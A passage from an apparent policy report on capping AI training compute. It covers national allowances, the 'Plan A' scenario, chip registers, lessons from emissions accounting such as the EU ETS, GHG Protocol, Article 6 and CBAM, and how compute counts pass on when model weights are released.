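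A treaty could let each state decide how to divide its allowance. Equal shares are simple, but they give a start-up as much as the largest company and would encourage companies to split up. Shares based on past use favour the companies that already train the most, and would lead everyone to train as much as possible before the baseline year. An auction would raise money and send compute to whoever expected to earn the most from it, but universities and safety researchers would probably lose out unless the state reserved some for them.

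Shares based on how many chips a company owns would work badly, because leading developers neither own nor use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but it isn't clear that their AI laboratories use even half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic would get almost nothing, because they rent nearly all their chips.

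The shares could be small in any case. If the United States had an annual limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and divided it equally among five developers, each would get 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than half of the about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

The Diffusion Framework added company limits on top of a country's allocation rather than dividing it. A company from a middle-tier country that met strict security conditions could build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's basic allocation. American cloud companies seeking a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

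A government must also be able to enforce the shares. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that American laboratories and data centres are private property, that Congress controls legislation, and that courts would hear the owners' claims. So the United States could sign a treaty in good faith and still exceed its limit because one company used too much. Holding back part of the national allowance until late in the year would leave some room for error.

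### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for tracking chips nationally is "Plan A", the course of action recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Published in July 2026, it is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to AI far more capable than people, and delay such AI until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, summarises the arrangement:

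1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which comes from only a few companies and factories.
2. They locate existing chips from sales records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

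Plan A would supply most of the records that a national ledger needs, but it limits what models can do rather than a state's total compute. The United States and China raise that limit together. World compute under the plan grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The United States' share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%.

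Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this growth could make the plan dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the build-up. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. Plan A is meant to deter cheating by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could reach them. (Under a location rule, most American compute would then count as Mongolia's.) Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other side's data centres if it knew that it would lose its own.

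Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, which is much closer to a national compute limit. It acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, and software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought leans toward limiting hardware first, mainly because a government can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips already built.

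*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic's essay, objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In the scenario, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threats. The critic also doubts that China would consider itself far enough behind to accept such invasive inspections. One of the plan's authors replied that handling disputes case by case, with everyone able to see the research, would still be better than the present situation. A numerical limit on each state would settle some of these disputes in advance, because governments would not need to agree on whether a particular method was dangerous. But they would first have to agree on the numbers, and a move from an 80–8 split to 35–20 would be very hard to negotiate.

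### Registers, sites and proof of use

An inspector needs a register of the owner, location and eventual destruction of every AI chip. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, includes a directory of chip owners for this purpose. The register wouldn't have to cover ordinary electronics. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A mainly concerns chips like the H100, which cost about $40,000 each, and that combining hundreds of consumer chips to replace one of them is very inefficient.

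Registering new chips at the factory is fairly easy, but many existing ones have disappeared from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute, and that many could perform 8.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Trade statistics can help find such gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

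States would also declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could eventually confirm their own location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, although someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Satellite images offer an independent check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and data on chips. Such an estimate could expose a declaration that was far from the truth, but not one that left out a few thousand chips. Scher and colleagues' agreement also permits unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, and a thousand of these could together perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

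The hardest part is proving that chips were used for something other than training. Company workload logs would provide much of the evidence, but a state may not trust another state's companies, and inspecting the workloads themselves could expose private conversations. The critic of Plan A worries that such inspection could let governments read nearly everything people asked an AI.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but would have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The method suits large models better than small ones, because 128 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and could complete a run at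 the draft treaties' limit without an outside connection. The chips could also generate practice answers for a model being trained elsewhere, so their time shouldn't automatically count as non-training use.

Even a good register would miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them. If China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is ChinaTalk's figure, and hid the other 1.5%, those 42,000 could perform 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Plan A accepts this risk because it calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But that is still enough compute for hundreds of training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, or for one slightly larger than Grok 4's.

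### One very large run

The ledger records a state's total training compute for the year, but not how the state divided it among models. A total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP could be 1,300 models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each, or one model trained with more than twice the compute of Grok 4. The limit rules out a single run only if the run would use more than the whole annual allowance, or more than two annual allowances if it crosses New Year.

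An annual total also arrives too late to give warning of a large run. With 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145 days, so a developer could start in January and finish by June, long before the state's total for the year was known. In a country with many chips, the run might not be noticeable in that total. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Grok 4's training would be 1.4% of that, which is less than the likely error in most estimates of utilisation.

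Monthly accounts would arrive sooner but would still show only totals. Inspectors would have to know which chips were working together, and for how long, to notice a large run while it was happening. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips much as a national ledger would, but also having inspectors examine each large run before it begins.

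## What do greenhouse gas accounts show about keeping ledgers at several levels?

Governments and companies already count greenhouse gases in several overlapping ledgers. The same tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂) can appear in the accounts of a factory, the company that owns it, the country where it stands and the goods it makes. Each kind of account has its own rulebook and a rough counterpart in compute:

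| Emissions ledger | Main rulebook | Compute counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, such as a power plant | EU Emissions Trading System | Data centre |
| Company | GHG Protocol | Developer |
| State | UN inventory guidelines and the Paris Agreement | State's year |
| Product | EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism | Lineage |

The single training run has no good counterpart in greenhouse gas accounting, since nobody keeps a separate ledger for each firing of a furnace. Most of the records for all four units of a cap would come from the data centre, though it isn't one of those units.

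### The installation

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and some other sources, which produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. The EU issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one tonne of CO₂ or the equivalent in another gas, and the number falls every year (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*). Companies buy about 57% of the allowances at auction and get the rest free. The cap applies only to the total, so a single plant may emit any amount if its operator can obtain enough allowances.

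Each plant needs a monitoring plan, which the national authority must approve before the operator uses it. The plan sets out the meters, laboratory tests, formulas and checks that the operator will rely on, and any significant change needs fresh approval. For most fuels the calculation is:

emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the CO₂ released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. Suppose a plant burns 100,000 tonnes of coal that contains 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne and has an emission factor of 95 tonnes of CO₂ per thousand gigajoules. If all the carbon burns, the plant emits 237,500 tonnes of CO₂.

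The required accuracy depends on a plant's size. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), a guide for operators, describes four accuracy tiers for the quantity of fuel burned. The loosest allows an uncertainty of ±7.5% and the strictest ±1.5%. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must normally meet the strictest tier for all but their smallest fuel flows. In the coal example, the strictest tier limits the error from the fuel quantity to about 3,600 tonnes, compared with 17,800 at the loosest.

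An operator can use a lower tier if the better measurement would cost more than it is worth. Under the regulation, the improvement is worth €80 × yearly emissions × the reduction in uncertainty. In the guide's example, a better meter costs an extra €6,000 a year and reduces uncertainty by 0.3 percentage points on yearly emissions of 120,000 tonnes. The benefit is 80 × 120,000 × 0.003 = €28,800, so the operator has to buy the meter.

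After the year ends, an accredited verifier checks the operator's report, which is due by 31 March. By 30 September, the operator must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted. The penalty for each missing tonne is €100, adjusted upwards for inflation, and the authorities publish the names of offenders, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. The operator must still surrender the missing allowances. If an operator submits no report, the authority makes a deliberately high estimate of its emissions.

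Much of this could apply to a data-centre ledger. Small sites could report chip-hours with a standard utilisation figure, while large ones would have to measure utilisation. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, a far wider spread than the ETS allows for fuel.

The approved plan would also help when a developer's honest estimate is just below a compute cap and the true figure is just above it. The ETS has the same problem, because an operator can't surrender 237,500 allowances plus or minus 1.5%. Its rules therefore fix the method in advance and treat the result as the legal figure. The verification rules in EUR-Lex (2025) define a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error, not counting the uncertainty that the monitoring rules permit. If a compute cap worked the same way, the developer and regulator would argue about the formula before the run rather than after it.

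Another rule covers CO₂ that one plant pipes to another. If both plants measure the flow, both report the average of the two results. If the results differ by more than the approved uncertainty, the operators must report a more conservative figure that the authority approves. A cloud company and its customer could do the same with their compute figures. For EngGPT2, the hardware formula gave 5.5 × 10²² FLOP and the parameter formula gave 4.5 × 10²², so both ledgers would record 5.0 × 10²² if the regulator accepted a gap of that size.

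Operators may bank unused allowances for later years. In the ETS's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, they couldn't carry allowances into the next phase, and the price fell almost to zero once it was clear there were too many. Unlimited banking later allowed a surplus of about two billion allowances to build up. Since 2019, a reserve has withheld some allowances from auction when too many are in circulation. Operators can also borrow a little from the following year's allocation, because they receive each year's free allowances by 30 June, three months before they have to cover the previous year's emissions.

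The cap is under renegotiation. It is due to fall by 4.4% a year from 2028, which would bring it to zero in 2039. In July 2026, the Commission proposed reductions of 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, along with free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034. The conservation organisation WWF estimates that this would allow an extra two billion tonnes of emissions. Governments were still negotiating in November, when Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise meant to shield industry from rising costs. A compute cap set to fall on a fixed schedule would probably face similar pressure as it began to bind.

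### The company

Most large companies report their emissions under the GHG Protocol, a set of standards from two nonprofit organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. A company must first decide which operations are its own, and Altiorem's *The greenhouse gas protocol* summarises two approaches. Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership, so a 40% owner of a plant counts 40% of its emissions. Under the control approach, a company counts all emissions from the operations it controls and none from the rest. Control can mean financial control or the power to set operating policies.

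The company then sorts its emissions into three scopes. According to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, Scope 1 covers the company's own operations, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect sources, including its suppliers.

A developer's compute could be sorted in a similar way. Scope 1 would be compute on its own chips, Scope 2 compute on rented chips, and Scope 3 the compute behind base models, training data and research from others. A cap on Scope 1 alone would cover little, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. A cap on Scopes 1 and 2 would cover most of what a developer uses directly. Scope 3 would add inherited compute, such as NVIDIA's pre-training for Gnani.AI, but the developer would need its suppliers' records to calculate it.

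To show progress, a company compares its emissions with those of a base year. When companies merge, the GHG Protocol has them recalculate base-year emissions as if they had already been one company. Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year and 90,000 this year, and it buys another whose emissions fell from 50,000 to 45,000. Recalculating raises the base-year figure to 150,000 tonnes, so this year's combined 135,000 is a 10% reduction. Otherwise, emissions would appear to have risen from 100,000 to 135,000. A company doesn't recalculate for ordinary growth, such as building a new factory.

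This rule would remove some odd incentives a fixed limit creates for developers. Suppose each developer's annual allowance is a percentage of the compute it used in a base year. If developers with baselines of 3 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP merge, the new company's baseline is 5 × 10²⁶. If it later splits, the parts divide that baseline between them. Neither a merger nor a split changes the total allowance. However, a developer founded after the base year would have no baseline, so the regulator would need a separate reserve for newcomers.

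Both the boundary rules and the base-year rule may change. In late 2025, a working group was considering whether to keep all three ways of drawing the boundary, drop some or require a single one (GHG Protocol, 2025). *CS Full TWG Meeting 8* (GHG Protocol, 2026), the minutes of a later meeting, mentions new draft text on tracking emissions over time. In July 2026, GHG Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (GHG Protocol, 2026). Terrascope (2026), a carbon-accounting software company, expects a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard at the end of 2028. The current rules apply until then.

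### The state

Countries count their emissions under guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A national inventory covers emissions on a country's territory, whoever owns the source and wherever the products end up. If a Japanese company makes steel in Indonesia for a customer in France, the steelworks' emissions count in Indonesia's inventory.

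The accounts make exceptions where location is hard to establish. Emissions from road fuel are counted in the country where the fuel was sold, because sales are easier to record than journeys. Countries report emissions from international flights and shipping separately, and no country's total includes them. A compute treaty could have a similar gap if it left out chips in places that no member state was responsible for.

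Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and reports its progress every two years. A country can also pay for a reduction in another country and count it towards its own target. Both countries would like to claim that reduction, so Article 6 requires a "corresponding adjustment". The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How to Fully Operationalize Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* gives the basic case, in which the seller adds one tonne to its emissions count and the buyer subtracts one.

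Suppose one country emits 90 million tonnes against a target of 95 million, and another emits 105 million against a target of 100 million. The first sells 5 million tonnes of reductions to the second. The seller then adds 5 million tonnes to its reported emissions and the buyer subtracts 5 million, so they report 95 and 100 million tonnes, and the total is still 195 million. If only the buyer adjusted its figure, the two would report a total of 190 million tonnes despite emitting 195 million. C2ES's *What Does the COP26 Outcome on Article 6 Mean for Non-Party Stakeholders* (2022) explains that the adjustment ensures only the buyer can use the reduction.

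Moving rented compute from the host state's ledger to the user's would need the same kind of paired entry. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia perform like B200s, they could do about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Indonesia would subtract that amount and China would add it. If Indonesia subtracted it without China agreeing to add it, the compute would disappear from both ledgers.

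The Article 6 rules are complete, but countries have little experience using them. The Nature Conservancy's *Article 6 Explainer* reports that the 2025 UN climate conference left the rules almost unchanged and that most countries have now turned to implementing them. Technical experts review the transfers countries record, and the UN's climate secretariat must compile the lessons every year, according to UNFCCC (2025).

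### The product

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a price on the emissions from producing certain imports, so that foreign producers don't gain an advantage over European ones that pay for allowances. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The charge depends on the goods' "embedded emissions", which Sidley Austin's *A Guide to the EU CBAM* (2026) defines to include those of certain input materials, called precursors.

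The foreign producer starts with the emissions of the whole installation, works out which belong to each production process and then assigns them to the goods. For goods with precursors:

embedded emissions per tonne = (emissions of the process + embedded emissions of the precursors) ÷ tonnes produced

Suppose a mill emits 200 tonnes of CO₂ while making 1,000 tonnes of steel from 900 tonnes of pig iron, and each tonne of pig iron has 1.8 tonnes of embedded CO₂. The steel's embedded emissions are (200 + 900 × 1.8) ÷ 1,000 = 1.82 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of steel, and almost nine-tenths of that comes from the pig iron. The pig iron is like a base model that accounts for most of the compute in its lineage.

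A producer that doesn't know the emissions figure for a precursor can use an official default value. It may use actual figures for some precursors and defaults for others, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension*. A lineage ledger could treat undocumented ancestors the same way. The default should be higher than the likely true figure, because otherwise a developer whose base model used an unusually large amount of compute would do better not to report it.

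The arithmetic carries over less well to model lineages, because weights can be copied. A tonne of pig iron can go into only one batch of steel. If a producer divides its iron equally between two mills, each mill's steel carries half of the iron's emissions. If a factory later melts the two batches together, the halves add up to the original amount, and nobody has to know that the iron came from the same furnace. But two specialised models each inherit all the compute of their shared base, so adding their totals when they are merged would count the base twice. A lineage ledger therefore has to list every distinct ancestor, whereas CBAM can pass a single number down the chain.

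CBAM left its trial period at the start of 2026, and importers can buy certificates for their 2026 imports from 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism (Council of the EU, 2026, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*). The deal, which the EU still has to adopt, would add 417 products further along the supply chain from January 2028 (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*). A charge on steel but not on things made of steel gives importers a reason to buy finished steel goods instead. A cap that counted inherited weights but not teacher models would likewise give developers a reason to use distillation.

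### One tonne in several ledgers

One tonne of CO₂ from a Turkish steel mill that exports to Germany appears in the mill's monitoring records, its owner's Scope 1 emissions, Turkey's national inventory and the embedded emissions of the steel. If a German carmaker buys the steel, the tonne also appears in the carmaker's Scope 3 emissions. All five entries are correct because each account serves a different purpose, but adding them together would give five tonnes when the mill emitted one.

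Similarly, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can appear in a data centre's log, a developer's annual account, a state's total and a model's lineage. A treaty could cap all four totals without double counting, as long as it compared each total only with its own limit.

Adding overlapping entries causes double counting. Scope 1 figures can be added across companies if everyone draws boundaries in the same way, but Scope 3 figures can't, because one company's Scope 3 includes other companies' Scope 1. Lineage totals have the same problem, since many models share ancestors and each model's total includes the compute used to train them.

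Even Scope 1 figures stop adding up if companies choose different boundary rules. Suppose two companies own a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes, one with 60% of the shares and control, the other with 40%:

| Majority owner's rule | Minority owner's rule | Tonnes reported in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | Equity share | 100,000 |
| Control | Control | 100,000 |
| Control | Equity share | 140,000 |
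| Equity share | Control | 60,000 |

This is tolerable under the GHG Protocol because the protocol's main purpose is reporting. Under a cap on developers, the regulator would have to choose one rule for everyone. Otherwise, two partners could choose the combination in the last row and leave 40% of a joint cluster's compute out of both ledgers.

A tonne can also be charged twice without appearing twice in any one ledger. The EU plans a second trading system from 2028, mainly for road transport and heating, in which fuel suppliers surrender the allowances and pass on the cost. A factory in the existing system could pay for the same emissions twice, through its fuel bill and for its own allowances. To prevent this, factories must report how much of each supplier's fuel they burned. If a factory stores fuel from several suppliers, the rules count the oldest as burned first and divide each year's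 stock among suppliers in proportion to purchases.

A compute treaty would need similar conventions if two caps drew on the same scarce allowance. For example, if a cloud company and its customer both had to hold permits for the same chip-hours, the customer would effectively pay for two permits.

### How accurate are the accounts?

Independent measurements sometimes show large errors in official inventories. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) estimated that the industry leaked about 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, around 60% more than the government's inventory showed. They combined measurements taken at production sites and checked the results against aircraft data. They thought the inventory's methods missed emissions from equipment that was working abnormally. A standard utilisation figure for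 chips would have the same weakness as standard emission factors, which describe normal operation.

Methane leaks are much harder to count than CO₂ from burning fuel, so the 60% doesn't apply to power plants. The difference is still useful for judging a compute ledger, because accounts tend to be more accurate where there is a meter and a bill than where someone multiplies the number of machines by an assumed average.

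Company reports on supply chains are worse. In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021), Klaaßen and Stoll examined 56 large technology companies and found that their reports left out about half of their total emissions, or roughly 390 million tonnes. Some companies excluded whole categories of Scope 3 or counted only part of a category. Some also published lower figures in their own reports than they gave to CDP, which collects environmental data for investors. Most of these companies faced no limit on Scope 3 emissions, so developers under a binding cap would have a stronger reason to leave out the compute they get from others.

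Evidence that caps push emissions abroad is weaker than the political debate suggests. This effect, called carbon leakage, is the official reason for both free allowances and CBAM. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the ETS had moved emissions out of Europe. But allowances were cheap for much of that period and industry got many of them free, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a strict cap. The carbon price later rose about tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80.

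Compute would probably move more easily than steelmaking. A steel company has to build a new mill, find ore and ship the product, while a developer can rent chips in another country and send its data over a network, as Chinese developers already do in Southeast Asia. If only some states had a cap, low leakage from the ETS would be little reason to expect low leakage from the cap.

### What did outside verification achieve?

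ETS operators typically surrender allowances on time for more than 99% of their reported emissions, according to the Commission's reports on the carbon market. Emissions in the covered sectors have halved since 2005, partly because of cheaper renewable energy and other policies. The 99% figure doesn't measure whether operators report their emissions accurately.

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from an experiment on ordinary air pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 473 industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on smoke particles, while independent checks found that 59% did.

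For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

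Under the ETS, operators still hire their own verifiers, with accreditation and spot checks by the authorities as safeguards. European verifiers may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment, because they can lose their accreditation and the authorities can check their work against fuel bills. Compute auditors would at first have no long record and no obvious second source to be checked against, and they would depend on a few very large clients. Random assignment and central payment are therefore worth adopting from the start. Repeat checks would also be practical, since a second auditor could recalculate a run's compute from the same chip logs.

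### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of CO₂ does the same harm to the climate wherever it comes from. Only the total matters, so it makes sense to let a company that can reduce emissions cheaply sell its allowances to one that can't. Compute is different, because 10²⁷ FLOP divided among a thousand small models is much less worrying than the same amount in one model. If a thousand developers each had a tradable allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP, one buyer could collect them all and train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP without raising the total. Trading lowers the cost of a carbon cap, but it would defeat the purpose of a compute cap unless a separate limit applied to each run or lineage.

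The same applies to making up for a breach later. A company that emits too much can emit less the next year and leave the atmosphere in nearly the same state, but a developer that trains an illegally large model can't undo it by training less afterwards. The ETS is also slow, since an operator doesn't have to surrender allowances for January's emissions until September of the following year, some twenty months later. A hundred thousand H100s could complete four training runs the size of Grok 4's in that time.

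An inspector can also calculate a plant's CO₂ emissions from its metered fuel, because burning a known amount of carbon produces a known amount of CO₂. The inspector can check the result against fuel invoices if the buyer and seller are independent. Electricity bills and chip logs can similarly be used to set an upper bound on the number of operations a data centre performed. But an inspector can't tell from them which operations trained a model, because training and answering users rely on the same kinds of arithmetic.

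Emissions accounting has one similar problem. The ETS counts CO₂ from sustainable biomass, such as some wood, as zero, but when the biomass is burned with coal, the CO₂ from both leaves the chimney mixed. A laboratory can tell the two apart by testing for radiocarbon, which living plants contain and fossil fuels have lost. No test of the gas can show whether the wood was harvested sustainably, so operators must prove that with certificates from the supply chain. Compute has no equivalent of radiocarbon, so an inspector who wants to subtract non-training use must rely on indirect evidence such as workload logs.

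Finally, greenhouse gas accounts can be checked against the atmosphere. Scientists can measure how much CO₂ it contains and compare the increase with what countries have reported, and aircraft can detect methane that is missing from an inventory. Computation leaves no comparable trace, so once a training run is over, the only evidence of what the chips did is the records and the model itself.

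## What happens to a model's compute count when its weights are released?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, train them further and publish the result. A compute cap therefore needs rules on whether the developer's compute count for the model stops at release, and what count the next person to train the weights starts from.

The main rules are freeze, transfer and reset. They sound like three alternatives, but freezing concerns the developer that released the model, while transfer and reset concern whoever modifies it:

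- **Freeze:** the releaser's ledger stays at the total it had on release, whatever training other people do later.
- **Transfer:** the modifier's ledger opens with the model's full total.
- **Reset:** the modifier's ledger opens at zero.

A cap can therefore combine freezing with either transfer or reset. Suppose a model's total was R at release, and successive modifiers then added a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, each starting from the previous one's weights. The releaser's total is R if its ledger is frozen and R + a₁ + … + aₙ if it isn't. The last modifier's total is R + a₁ + … + aₙ under transfer, but only aₙ under reset.

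The freeze should apply only to training done by others. If the releaser trains the model further, its count continues from R. If it adopts a version that others have improved, the compute they used should also be added to its count. Otherwise, the releaser would benefit from the extra training without having it count toward the cap.

### Three modifiers under one cap

Suppose that under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and publishes the weights. A software company trains the model with another 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP and publishes its version. A bank adds the same amount to the software company's version, and a university adds the same amount to the bank's. In units of 10²³ FLOP, which makes the cap 10, the ledgers read:

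| Who trains the model | Compute added | Count under transfer | Count under reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Software company | 1.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Bank | 1.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| University | 1.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 |

If the compute count transfers with the weights, the bank breaks the cap. It could legally have added only 0.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what it wanted, which would have left none for the university. If the count resets, everyone complies, although the university's model has received 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a quarter more than the cap.

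Transfer limits how many times a model can be modified in succession, but not how many developers can modify the original release. If the software company, the bank and the university had all started from that release, each of their models would have a total of 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and be legal. Somebody could then average the three models' weights. Counting each ancestor once, the merged model's total would be 8 + (3 × 1.5) = 12.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the cap. Averaging takes so little arithmetic that an ordinary computer could do it, so inspectors watching data centres wouldn't notice. They could only refuse to approve large training runs that started from the merged weights.

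### What each rule encourages

Resetting the count when weights are released lets a developer get around the cap by publishing its model. Suppose the original developer wants to train its model for another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If it keeps the weights private, the total reaches 1.4 × 10²⁴ and exceeds the cap. If it publishes them, an independent company can do the same training with a count that starts from zero, and the developer can use the result if the company publishes it.

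Publishing also gives the model to competitors, so a developer that earns its money by selling access would rarely find this worthwhile, but one that publishes its models anyway would lose nothing. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a cap meant to contain dangerous models shouldn't reward publishing them.

A reset rule also needs a definition of release. Under the EU's AI Act, a licence doesn't count as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission for products with many users. But people can train weights released under such a licence just as easily, and they can train leaked weights, such as Mistral's Miqu-70B, without any licence. For counting compute, control over the weights matters more than the licence. The European Commission says such control may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through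 the developer's online service. In a later set of answers, the EU's AI Office also considers who has operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Transfer gives the right total for the model but can severely restrict developers who add little compute of their own. AllenAI's preference training of Tülu 405B took only about 1/80,000 of the compute Meta used to train the original model. Under a lineage cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with transfer, AllenAI's model would have forty times the permitted compute, almost entirely because of Meta's training.

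Modifiers also have to trust the releaser's figure. If the developer in the example declared 8 × 10²³ FLOP with the 30% margin the EU accepts, the true total could have been above the cap before the software company started.

Someone who modifies an open model in the EU may have no official figure for its training compute. Providers normally have to record the computing resources they used in technical documentation for the authorities, but the European Commission says providers of open-source models may be exempt if the model poses no systemic risk. A transfer rule would have to require a published total for every release and protect modifiers who relied on that total in good faith.

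Under transfer, the releaser also determines how much compute others can add to the model. If it publishes a model at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, each modifier can add at most 10²² FLOP before reaching the cap. A developer that wants others to build on its model would have to stop training well below the cap.

If the count weren't frozen, other people's compute would be added to the releaser's total. A thousand hobbyists using 10²¹ FLOP each would add 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the whole cap. The releaser couldn't prevent this or even find out about it, so its only safe choice would be not to publish.

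EU law has a mild version of this problem. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible for a model after someone else slightly modifies it, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The modifier has no legal duty to tell the provider what it changed. Orrick suggests contracts with reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning, but a model released on such terms could lose its open-source status. These difficulties arise from documentation duties alone. Counting other people's compute toward the releaser's total would deter release much more, so freezing that total at release seems the only workable rule.

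### The EU's one-third test

A middle course is to ignore small modifications and transfer the count only for large ones. The EU uses a threshold of this kind to decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, using a third of the original model's training compute is the main indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In the example, a third is about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so none of the three modifiers would reach it.

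If a modifier can't be expected to know the original total and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The model in the example would normally be in the lower category. If its developer kept the total secret and nobody could estimate it, the software company, the bank and the university would all exceed the limit. Because of the developer's secrecy, these modifiers would face a fallback test eight times stricter than the test with the true figure.

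An earlier draft used a fixed limit of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for every modification, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission used a share instead because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model with a billion parameters and 6 × 10²² for one with 100 billion. The draft limit would have applied only to the larger model, although the amount of data was the same.

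The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the one-third level for now. The test also leaves several questions open:

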